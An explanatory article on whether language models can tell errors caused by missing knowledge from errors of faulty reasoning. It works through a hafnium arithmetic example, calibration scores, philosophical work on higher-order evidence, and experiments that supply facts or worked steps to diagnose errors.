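# Can language models tell missing knowledge from mistaken reasoning?

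## Two reasons an answer may be wrong

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. When people ask them about subjects such as medicine, law and chemistry, an answer may be wrong for two reasons. The model may lack a fact that the question depends on, or have a false one in its place. Or it may have every fact it needs but make a mistake in reasoning from those facts. The two failures can look the same to a reader, but they need different fixes, so it matters whether a model can tell them apart.

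### Stored facts and written reasoning

A model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that set how strongly each part of its network affects the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters when the model makes mistakes. For example, the training text includes the statement that the metal hafnium has atomic number 72, and the adjustments leave the model able to complete that statement without anyone entering the fact by hand. Stored knowledge means the facts that a model can produce from its parameters, without looking anything up.

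An early account of the mechanism came from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). The transformer, the design behind most current language models, contains feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Such a layer takes a list of numbers x, standing for the text so far, and computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a key, a pattern that the text may match to some degree. The function f turns the match scores into weights, and the layer uses these weights to sum the rows of V, the values. If a key matches text about hafnium's atomic number, its value can push the output towards "72". *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) recounts how researchers later located particular facts in models' parameters and edited them.

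Reasoning seems to draw more on other parts of the network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, summarise evidence that the lower and middle layers often support factual associations, while the upper layers matter for arithmetic and some multi-step work. They warn against reading this as a strict division. They describe retrieval and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, where retrieval brings up information with little or no change and reasoning derives something new by calculating, comparing or combining.

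A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. The "empty shelves" in the title are facts the model never stored, and the "lost keys" are stored facts it cannot recall. Both count as missing knowledge here, because the model does not have the fact when it answers.

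A model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. One complete chain of thought is a trace. Whatever the model has written becomes part of its input, so it can use a number from the first line when it writes the second. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before answering, often by rewarding it when its answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that starts high up and ends up ground and drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and invented a justification for every line. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Both models had presumably stored the fact that people grind coffee.

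A model can know the facts a question requires and still fail to combine them. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt built questions from facts that models generally know and required an immediate answer, with no chain of thought. One question adds hafnium's atomic number to 1900 and asks on what day of the month that film year's Oscar winner for best supporting actress was born. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that required linking two facts and 34% of those that required linking three. With four, every model was at or near chance. But when Greenblatt switched to better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's score on two-fact questions rose from 31% to 52%, which suggests that some of the errors were failures of recall.

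*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which Claude recalled a fact and then reasoned from it. Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is. Internal activity representing "Dallas is in Texas" came first, and the model then connected it to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model therefore used the recalled state to reach its answer, and that state could be wrong even when the next step worked correctly.

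### One question, two wrong answers

The instruction "Square the atomic number of hafnium and add the digits of the result" requires one fact and two steps of working. The table shows a correct trace and two that fail.

| Trace | Atomic number | Square | Sum of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72 | 5184 | 18 |
| Knowledge error | 74 | 5476 | 22 |
| Reasoning error | 72 | 5284 | 19 |

In the knowledge error, the model gives hafnium the atomic number of tungsten, 74. It then correctly squares 74 to get 5476 and adds the digits to get 22. In the reasoning error, the model uses the right atomic number but gets its square wrong by 100, then correctly adds the digits of that wrong square.

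A reader who does not know the answer sees two tidy traces of equal length, and a model might write "90% confident" under either. Anthropic found a possible reason why a model would answer 74 instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Claude declines to answer by default, but a signal for familiar names switches that default off. The signal can misfire when Claude recognises a name but has nothing else stored about it, and Claude then makes something up. A model that recognises "hafnium" but cannot produce its number could go wrong in the same way.

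Knowledge uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model has a needed fact and has it right. Reasoning uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model reasoned correctly from the facts it had. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, though it is debatable whether reasoning uncertainty is a separate kind. They also observe that users struggle to tell whether a model's uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or the randomness with which models pick words.

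### Detection, attribution and localisation

Three abilities are easy to confuse. Detection is recognising that an answer is probably wrong. Attribution is recognising the likely cause, in this case missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Localisation is recognising which step of the reasoning went wrong.

Suppose a second model answers the hafnium question with 18. Its disagreement casts doubt on both 22 and 19, but this only detects possible errors and doesn't show the cause of either one.

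School arithmetic is enough to attribute an error to the working in the trace that starts with 72 and ends in 19, whatever the true atomic number of hafnium is. Since 72 is a multiple of nine, so is its square, and the digits of any multiple of nine add up to a multiple of nine, which 19 is not. This check doesn't show whether the model squared or added incorrectly. To localise the error, someone has to go through the steps and see that 5, 2, 8 and 4 do add up to 19, but 72 times 72 is not 5284.

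No such method works on the trace that ends in 22, because every line follows from the one before. Only a comparison with something outside the trace can show that the 74 is wrong. That comparison also shows both the cause of the error and its location, because the question uses a single fact. If the question used three facts, a diagnosis of "missing knowledge" would still leave open which of them was wrong.

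*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) addresses another difficulty with localisation, which is that the step a checker first flags may come after the step that introduced the error. The rule of nines, for example, flags 19, which the model reached by adding correctly. (The paper calls finding the original step "attribution", so the terms need care.) A correct final answer also does not prove that the trace is sound. A model that swapped two digits and wrote 5814 for the square would still arrive at 18.

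Researchers have built tests of these abilities. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a test in which people look for a single error planted in a correct trace, then choose its type from a list that includes "incorrect calculation" and "incorrect premise". The incorrect premises contradict the problem or an earlier step, so a careful reader can catch them from the text alone. The 74 contradicts neither, so it is harder to catch. *MMErroR* (2026) asks models that handle images as well as text whether a trace contains an error and, if so, what type, with misapplied knowledge and faulty reasoning as separate options. Every trace in its current release contains an error, so a model that always answered "error present" would get full marks for detection, and only the choice of type tests much.

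### What confidence scores measure

Stated confidence is the probability or verbal rating of correctness that a model gives when asked. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives many answers 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be right. Confidence can also be measured in other ways, such as from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model may be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on another.

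Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. It gives 80% confidence to five of them, four of which are right, and 40% to the other five, two of which are right. Confidence equals accuracy in each group, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on this. It sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the answers:

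ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N the total. Both gaps are zero, so the ECE is 0.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At 80% confidence, the squared difference is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one. At 40%, it is 0.36 for a right answer and 0.16 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.0, so the Brier score is 0.20.

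AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the other 10 are ties. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

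The scores come apart once the confidences change and the ten answers stay the same:

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to five (four right), 40% to five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% to all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% to the six right, 80% to the four wrong | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 100% to the six right, 0% to the four wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |

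Reporting 60% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated when 60% of the answers are right, but it doesn't help find the bad ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point with a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The third row ranks the answers perfectly, but its confidence numbers are far too high. This is why *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to give better confidence estimates, reports all three scores together. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the 80% and 90% answers in the third row shared a bin, average confidence would be 86% against an accuracy of 60%, and the ECE would fall from 0.38 to 0.26 with no change in the model.

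The table doesn't record why an answer was wrong. All three scores are calculated only from each answer's confidence and whether it was right. If two of the four wrong answers came from a wrong atomic number and two from bad arithmetic, swapping those causes would leave every figure in the table unchanged. Even the ideal model in the last row gives all four errors 0% confidence, which separates them from the right answers but doesn't distinguish knowledge errors from reasoning errors. Testing that distinction would require a different score, designed to be higher for knowledge errors than for reasoning errors, and an AUROC computed over the wrong answers alone. The ideal model's confidence would score 0.5 on that test.

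Most developers do not publish even ordinary calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no such figures.

### Looking up and working again

A lookup fixes the knowledge error. It replaces 74 with 72, and the same correct steps then give 18. Recomputing doesn't help, because 74 squared is always 5476, and a reader might take the repeated 22 as confirmation. A lookup doesn't fix the reasoning error, because it returns the 72 that the model already had, but a fresh attempt at the square has a good chance of giving 5184. Both remedies take extra work, so it helps to know which one a given answer needs.

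*FinEval-KR* (2025), a test of models on financial problems, looks for the cause of an error by supplying the knowledge that the answer lacked. A judge model identifies that knowledge, and the tested model tries again with it provided. If the error goes away, the test attributes it to missing knowledge; if the same step fails again, to poor reasoning. The second inference is weaker, since a model may ignore the knowledge provided and keep using its own wrong fact.

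Reasoning for longer is a poor substitute for looking up a missing fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, which they answered from stored knowledge while reasoning at different lengths. Longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy for most of the models, and several gave more wrong answers, largely because they attempted questions they had declined when reasoning for less time. In one trace, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that year, which was wrong. The paper also gives a theoretical reason: if a fact does not follow from anything else available to the model, further computation by the same fixed model cannot add information about it.

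Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, and found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not directly produce. This does not necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues, who mostly compared more thinking with less and grant that switching it on can help. Whether thinking helps also depends on what the model is missing. A model that cannot produce hafnium's atomic number directly may still have stored that hafnium comes right after lutetium, number 71, and can then count up by one. If it has none of the surrounding facts either, it will have to look the number up.

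## Whether doubt about one's own reasoning is a separate kind of uncertainty

A bookkeeper can have every figure in a column right and still be unsure whether they added them correctly. Philosophers argued over this doubt long before language models existed. Some treat it as a separate kind of uncertainty, with its own evidence and remedy. Others think someone who has reasoned well should stand by the result, whatever they learn about their own fallibility.

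### Hume's argument

David Hume's *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), begins with mathematics, where doubt seems least warranted. The rules of proof are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes. So a mathematician who finishes a proof must also ask how often their reasoning has gone wrong on similar questions. Hume observes that mathematicians already take this into account. They trust a new proof more each time they go through it, and more still when their friends approve of it, although the proof stays the same.

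Peter Millican, in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume*, gives an example in which doubt about one's own reasoning has a monetary value. Suppose someone solves a quadratic equation and will lose £1,000 if their answer is wrong. If they get such equations right about 95% of the time, they can prudently pay up to £50 for insurance. Nothing about the equation is random, so the insurance covers only the risk that they made a mistake.

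Hume then extends the argument until it threatens every belief:

1. Every judgement comes from a faculty that sometimes errs, so a thinker must correct it with a second judgement about how reliable that faculty is.
2. The second judgement is only probable too, so it needs a third to correct it, and so on without end.
3. Each correction weakens the original belief, even when the verdict is favourable.
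4. Any finite quantity that goes on shrinking forever comes to nothing.
5. Reason, if people followed it strictly, would therefore leave them with no beliefs at all.

Hume thought people go on believing despite repeated doubts about their own reasoning, because nature compels them to. After a correction or two, he thought, the reflections become too strained to have much effect. He took this as evidence that belief rests more on custom and feeling than on reasoning.

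The main objection is to the third premise. As Millican points out, an estimate of 95% may be wrong, but it could be too low as easily as too high. If the solver's true success rate is equally likely to be 93% or 97%, the chance that x = 16 is right is still 95%. He also sees no reason to keep correcting the estimate, because it depends on the solver's record with equations, and that record stays the same however well they judge their own reliability. The fourth premise is mathematically false. If the first correction removes 5% of a belief's strength, the next 2.5%, the next 1.25% and so on, about 90% of it survives all of them.

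These objections don't challenge Hume's starting point, that a record of past mistakes is a reason to doubt a calculation even though it has no bearing on the numbers in it.

### The pilot in thin air

The best-known modern example comes from Elga's *Lucky to be rational* (2008). A pilot does some tricky calculations and concludes that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair reasoning without making the person feel unwell. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, the instrument readings support one of the two answers to a degree of 0.99, and the pilot, Aisha, has correctly worked out which. But she knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

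The altitude makes no difference to whether the fuel will last. Yet Elga argues that the pilot should become much less confident, even if she happened to make no mistake. Philosophers call what she has learned higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the quality of someone's thinking rather than about its subject.

Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) draws a distinction very close to that between knowledge uncertainty and reasoning uncertainty. People can be wrong because their evidence is limited, however well they reason from it, or because they make mistakes in thinking. For example, an updated weather forecast helps with limited evidence, while learning that one's own forecasts are always too sunny reveals a mistake in thinking.

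In another of Christensen's cases, a man hears that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. He then learns that his coffee contained a drug that ruins the logical reasoning of 80% of people without their noticing. He is not missing any facts, and his conclusion follows from the two statements. Christensen still thinks the man should become less confident in it, even if he happens to be immune to the drug.

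This evidence seems unusual in two ways. First, its effect depends on who is thinking, since a friend who knows about the coffee but drank none of it can be sure about Ferdinand. Second, it makes the thinker set aside good reasons. Aisha cannot argue that she got the right answer and must therefore be immune to hypoxia, because that argument relies on the calculation in question. By contrast, if the fuel gauge were faulty, everyone who had relied on it would have to think again, but Aisha could still trust her arithmetic.

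*Epistemic Self-Doubt* (Roush, 2017) describes one way to decide how far Aisha's confidence should fall. Thinkers treat themselves like measuring instruments and match their confidence to their expected reliability, which for Aisha would mean 50%. But Roush also notes that evidence of unreliability should not always override a thinker's original confidence. If a known practical joker claims with a smirk to have drugged someone's drink, that person may reasonably stay as confident as before.

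### The case for standing firm

Some philosophers think that Aisha should stay confident because her readings still support the same conclusion, despite the news about altitude. If the readings entail that she has enough fuel, and rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, then lowering her confidence breaks that requirement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of this view. On the "steadfast" version, Aisha should dismiss the warning. On the "level-splitting" version, she should remain confident about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that confidence. One of its defenders, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, argues that rules with exceptions for self-doubt lead to a regress. A thinker could come to doubt the exception too, which would call for another exception, and so on. Ending the regress requires a rule that self-doubt cannot override,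 and then it is unclear why the original rule could not have been that one.

Both versions have awkward results. A steadfast Aisha might fly a plane full of passengers across the Pacific. A level-splitting Aisha could make many such calculations, count each conclusion as correct because she still believes it, and infer from her seemingly perfect record that she is immune.

Neither version is much help to a passenger who has not seen the readings and cannot do the sum. The passenger knows only that a pilot at that altitude produced the answer, so the best available guide is how often such pilots are right. Someone who reads a language model's answer but cannot check it is in much the same position.

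### What standard probability leaves out

Aisha's doubt also conflicts with the mathematics of probability. In *Rationality for the Self-Aware* (2021), Christensen has a pilot deduce a conclusion from two reliable statements about people's birthdays before she notices her altitude. She has no reason to doubt the statements, and because they entail the conclusion, the rules of probability require her to be at least as confident in the conclusion as in both statements together. She breaks this requirement if doubt about her deduction makes her any less confident in the conclusion than that.

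This is one form of the problem of logical omniscience. As Halpern explains in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, the standard formal models of knowledge describe agents who know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show how the problem arises for probability, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Whenever A implies B, the probability of B must be at least that of A:

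if A ⇒ B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)

A perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. It must give a false claim about the digit a probability of 0, and can never give it 10% while the calculation is unfinished.

The same problem arises with the hafnium question. Standard probability can represent a model that is 70% sure that the atomic number is 72 and 30% sure that it is 74. But standard probability gives "72 squared is 5184" a probability of 1 and "72 squared is 5284" a probability of 0, so it cannot represent a model that is unsure whether it multiplied correctly.

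One response is that standard probability describes an ideal reasoner, and that doubts about arithmetic are a human failing. But Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues that even ideal rationality does not require certainty about every logical truth, because such certainty can conflict with the requirement to believe in proportion to the evidence.

### A market in unproved statements

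Garrabrant and colleagues set out to assign sensible probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. They imagine a computer running a known program. Someone may be unsure of its output because the input depended on a coin toss they did not see, or because they have not had time to work out what the program does. They can resolve the second doubt by thinking alone, but the first requires an observation.

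Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement is like a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, and the statement's probability is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell that share. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements each day, while traders look for patterns in the prices and try to profit from them. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

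Suppose the reasoner prices shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, for one far-off digit after another. A trader could sell all these shares and make an average profit of 40 cents each, because only about one in ten would eventually pay out a dollar. To stop the losses, the reasoner has to lower its price to about 10 cents, which matches the sensible probability for a digit that nobody has calculated yet. Once the prover reaches a particular digit, the price can move to $1 or $0.

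Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard, and that its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit. They call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

Logical induction also fits an unfinished calculation better than a finished one that may be wrong. Its background theorem prover never makes a mistake, so the reasoner only has to wait for the results. Aisha has already finished her calculation, and she worries that her own reasoning is faulty.

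### Long chains of steps

Even a small doubt about each step can become a large doubt about the result. If each of n steps is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the probability that all of them are right is

P = pⁿ

If each reasoning step is 99% reliable, the probability that every step is correct is 0.82 for 20 steps and 0.37 for 100. Hume made a similar point about merchants' accounts, which become less certain as they get longer. He added that if every single addition were certain, the total would be too, so doubt about the total must come from some doubt about the single additions.

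Independence means that a mistake at one step does not change the probability of a mistake at another. That is a strong assumption for a language model, which may go wrong at several steps because it misread the question once. Suppose a model gets every step wrong in 1% of its traces and makes no mistakes in the rest. Each step is 99% reliable, and a 100-step trace is entirely correct with probability 0.99. If instead every 100-step trace contained exactly one mistake, steps would still be 99% reliable on average, but no trace would be entirely correct. Reliability per step is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of a long trace unless one also knows whether mistakes cluster.

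The formula also assumes that mistakes stay where they are. If the model catches and corrects a share r of its slips before moving on, and never spoils a correct step, the probability becomes

P = (p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ

| Share of slips corrected | 20 steps all right | 100 steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Half | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Four in five | 0.96 | 0.82 |

If a model corrected four in five of its mistakes, it could work through 100 steps about as reliably as it could otherwise work through 20. Experiments are needed to show whether models catch their mistakes that often.

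Multiplying probabilities combines uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about reasoning. A model that is 95% likely to have the right facts, and 80% likely to reason correctly if it does, has a 76% chance of getting everything right. If the two figures are swapped, the chance is the same. Both models should report 76% confidence, but the first would gain more from checking its reasoning and the second from looking up facts.

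### Where machine learning puts it

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty differently, into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in whatever a model is predicting, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the aleatoric kind with a fair coin. No amount of extra training data would let a model do better than predicting a 50% chance of heads. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the model gets more data, either in training or in the prompt.

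A model's doubt about the square of 72 does not fit well as either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, because the answer is not random and the model needs no more data about 72 to find it. Even so, researchers often count such doubt as epistemic. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to test whether a model knows enough to answer a question, using both factual questions and mathematical reasoning. Under that approach, an algebra mistake counts as a gap in knowledge, just as a forgotten date does.

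In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues treat reasoning uncertainty as a separate category but label it "mixed", because it is aleatoric when the problem is ambiguous and epistemic when the model cannot reason robustly. They list it alongside input uncertainty (from unclear prompts), parameter uncertainty (from gaps in training) and prediction uncertainty (variation between repeated answers). But their reasoning uncertainty also covers multi-step retrieval, where a step may fail because the model did not find a fact. Classifying a step's uncertainty this way therefore doesn't show whether the doubt is about the facts or the reasoning.

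Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, go further and deny that reasoning uncertainty is a basic kind at all. They follow the process by which a model produces text and find four places where variation can enter:

- the input, which may be ambiguous
- the parameters, since training could have produced other plausible values
- the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words
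- the procedure that picks a word from those probabilities, often at random

Reasoning uncertainty, in their account, is what builds up as variation from these sources passes from one step to the next.

This is a reasonable account of why a model's answers vary, but an answer can be wrong without varying, as when a model always writes 5284 instead of 5184 for the square of 72. Parameter uncertainty covers this error, since other parameters might have given the right square. But it also covers a model that always gives hafnium the atomic number 74 instead of 72, so it doesn't distinguish mistaken reasoning from missing knowledge. Reasoning uncertainty can still be a useful category even if it has more basic causes. Ou and colleagues compared 21 ways of measuring uncertainty on trivia questions, school mathematics and programming, and found that how well a method worked depended on the type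 of task.

### Whether more computation can settle it

Garrabrant and colleagues' example of the computer suggests that uncertainty is about reasoning if more computation alone could remove it, and about knowledge if removing it takes new information. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) formalizes a point that Zhao and colleagues also make, that even unlimited reasoning can reveal information but never create it. For example, a reasoner given "P" and "if P then Q" can reach Q in one step, but no number of steps will get it from those premises to an unrelated fact R.

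New information can often replace computation, but not the reverse. For example, a printed table of squares can correct the answer 5284 without anyone multiplying. So the useful test is whether computation would have been enough to correct the error without the table.

Whether doubt about one's own reasoning is a separate kind of uncertainty depends on how much computation is available and how the reasoner uses it. No computer can calculate a sufficiently remote digit of π, even though no facts needed to calculate it are missing. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that people find it very hard to tell whether a large number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. But anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 knows at once that it is composite.

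An error in a memorised product is harder to classify. A model may have seen "72 × 72 = 5184" so often in training that it recalls the answer instead of multiplying. If it recalls 5284, it has made a knowledge error, because the fact it stored is wrong. But it could correct the error without new information, by doing the multiplication. A slip in long multiplication could also have produced 5284.

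Facts that models recall only after reasoning are a bigger problem, because there are many of them. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on factual questions, most of which needed only one fact, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped all three models. On one test, it nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once in many attempts.

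They then replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original trace. Although the phrase contains no reasoning steps or information about the question, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra computation seems to have mattered. On the first set, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens, the small pieces in which models process text, and then declined.

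Real reasoning helped more than filler, largely because the model recalled related facts before answering. But when it made up some of those facts, its answer was more likely to be wrong. In such a trace, a knowledge error in the middle causes a failure of recall at the end, and it is hard to say which kind of uncertainty the model should have reported.

Of the stored facts that Calderon and colleagues identified as "lost keys", more than a third remained inaccessible even after thinking. They also found a smaller group of facts that models showed no sign of having stored but could supply after thinking, perhaps by inferring them from other facts or making an educated guess.

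A wrong rule poses a different problem, because repeating the calculation doesn't reveal it. A model that took squaring to mean doubling would get 144 for the square of 72 each time, with no arithmetic error. It might discover the problem by trying the rule on 10, if it knew that 10 squared is 100. Otherwise someone would have to tell it the right rule.

| Error | What it concerns | Would more computation alone fix it? |
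|---|---|---|
| Hafnium's number was never stored, and nothing stored implies it | A fact | No |
| The model multiplies 72 by 72 and slips | The working | Usually |
| The model recalls a wrong square for 72 | A fact | Yes, if it multiplies |
| A stored fact comes back only after thinking | A fact | Yes |
| A stored fact does not come back even after thinking | A fact | Not with the thinking tried |
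| The model follows a wrong rule perfectly | A rule, part fact and part method | Only if it tests the rule on a known case |

The wrongly recalled square and the fact that comes back after thinking don't fit the proposed distinction, because both are errors about facts that computation can fix. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy for a particular model with a particular amount of computation, but it does not reliably identify the cause. If the model changes 5284 to 5184 on a second attempt, a reviewer can tell that it needed no new information, but not whether it first multiplied badly or remembered the wrong product.

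## Sorting wrong answers into missing knowledge and faulty reasoning

To test whether models can identify why their answers are wrong, an experimenter needs wrong answers with known causes. The reasoning trace gives some evidence, but a model that recalls the wrong square for 72 can write the same line as one that multiplies incorrectly. Researchers therefore look for evidence beyond the trace, most directly by giving the model something it may have lacked and asking again.

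### Supplying the fact or the working

In one run of this intervention test, the experimenter tells the model the fact that the question depends on and checks whether it answers correctly. In a separate run, the experimenter withholds the fact and supplies the worked computation. For the hafnium question, a note saying "72 squared is 5184" would also give away the atomic number. The experimenter can avoid this by listing the squares of all the numbers from 70 to 79, with the sum of each square's digits.

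| Original trace | Model learns that the atomic number is 72 | Model receives the list of squares and digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from 74, ends in 22 | 18, repaired | 22, still wrong |
| Starts from 72, ends in 19 | 19, still wrong if the slip recurs | 18, repaired |

A model that corrects its answer after being given a missing fact may not have needed that fact. If it squares 72 correctly half the time, a retry will fix about half of its errors on that problem, even if the added information is useless. A fair test therefore compares these retries with ones that add nothing useful. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) describes such a test. Models retried questions they had failed, with help that ranged from a random piece of knowledge, or one they had already used correctly, to everything they had misapplied or left out. If a random piece helps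 as much as the missing one, the missing knowledge probably didn't cause the error.

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) reports that models often failed even after receiving the facts they needed. Sometimes they did not use the facts, and sometimes they used all of them but still reasoned badly. A repeated wrong answer alone does not show which of these happened. A model could also reach the right answer from an outdated fact, such as the name of a former US president. The experimenter therefore has to read the new reasoning trace as well as the new answer.

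*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used an intervention to check labels that people had assigned by reading traces. Each question shows a drawing of a molecule or reaction, describes an observed effect, and offers four explanations that point to different parts of the drawing. A chemist sorted the wrong answers into three groups: the model misread the drawing, lacked the relevant chemistry, or had both right but misjudged which part was the main cause. Three experts re-sorted all 850 errors from three models and assigned the same type in 96.5% of cases. GPT-5.4 got 140 of 600 questions wrong, and 100 of those were errors of judgement. When the researchers supplied the features of the drawing and the relevant chemistry, most of the misreadings and knowledge gaps went away, but most of the judgement errors remained.

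That is roughly the pattern in the hafnium table. Still, some of the judgement errors may reflect a lack of more specialised knowledge. A chemist who answered without seeing the source papers got 60 of GPT-5.4's 100 right, and most of the ones he missed were outside his field.

*HPFA* (2026) applies the same idea to single steps. It defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest step whose replacement lets the model reach the right answer. To test a step, the experimenter keeps everything before it, replaces it, and has the model redo everything after it. In the trace that ends in 22, replacing either 74 with 72 or 5476 with 5184 would give 18. The 74 comes first, so it is the root cause. This method locates the error but doesn't distinguish errors of knowledge from errors of reasoning. It may also identify the wrong step, because when the model redoes the later steps, it may happen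 not to repeat a random slip, which makes an earlier, correct step look like the root cause.

Remedies that do several things at once are less informative about why a model failed. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are models that work through a task using software tools. They labelled each failure by cause before looking at the results of any remedy. Among the remedies that kept the same model, having the surrounding software report errors and allow retries helped most with failures in carrying out actions. The planned remedy for both faulty reasoning and missing facts was a stronger model. This worked well, but a stronger model usually knows more and reasons better, so the improvement doesn't separate the two causes. In 59.7% of comparisons, no single remedy led to success. An independent judge could not reproduce the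 labels on one set of maths questions, and Jin and colleagues left that set out of the analysis.

### Errors without the knowledge and errors despite it

Another approach is to find out what the model knows before looking at its mistakes. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) did this for trivia questions with short answers in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They asked each question six times, once with the model always choosing its most likely next word and five times with some randomness. They counted the model as having the knowledge if all six answers were right and as lacking it if none were. They set aside questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time.

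They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with different text around them. One version told the model to be factual, and another was written in the voice of an invented character. A third described two students who only needed to barely pass a test, and included some typos. A fourth put three questions with wrong answers before the real question. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, between 4% and 24% of the answers were now wrong. The wrong examples caused the most errors, but even the instruction to be factual led to errors in 4–12% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when given this instruction.

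Simhi and colleagues also tried to correct both groups of errors by adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text". Depending on the model and the setting, this corrected 9–51% of the errors made when the model knew the answer, but only about 1–3% of those made when it did not.

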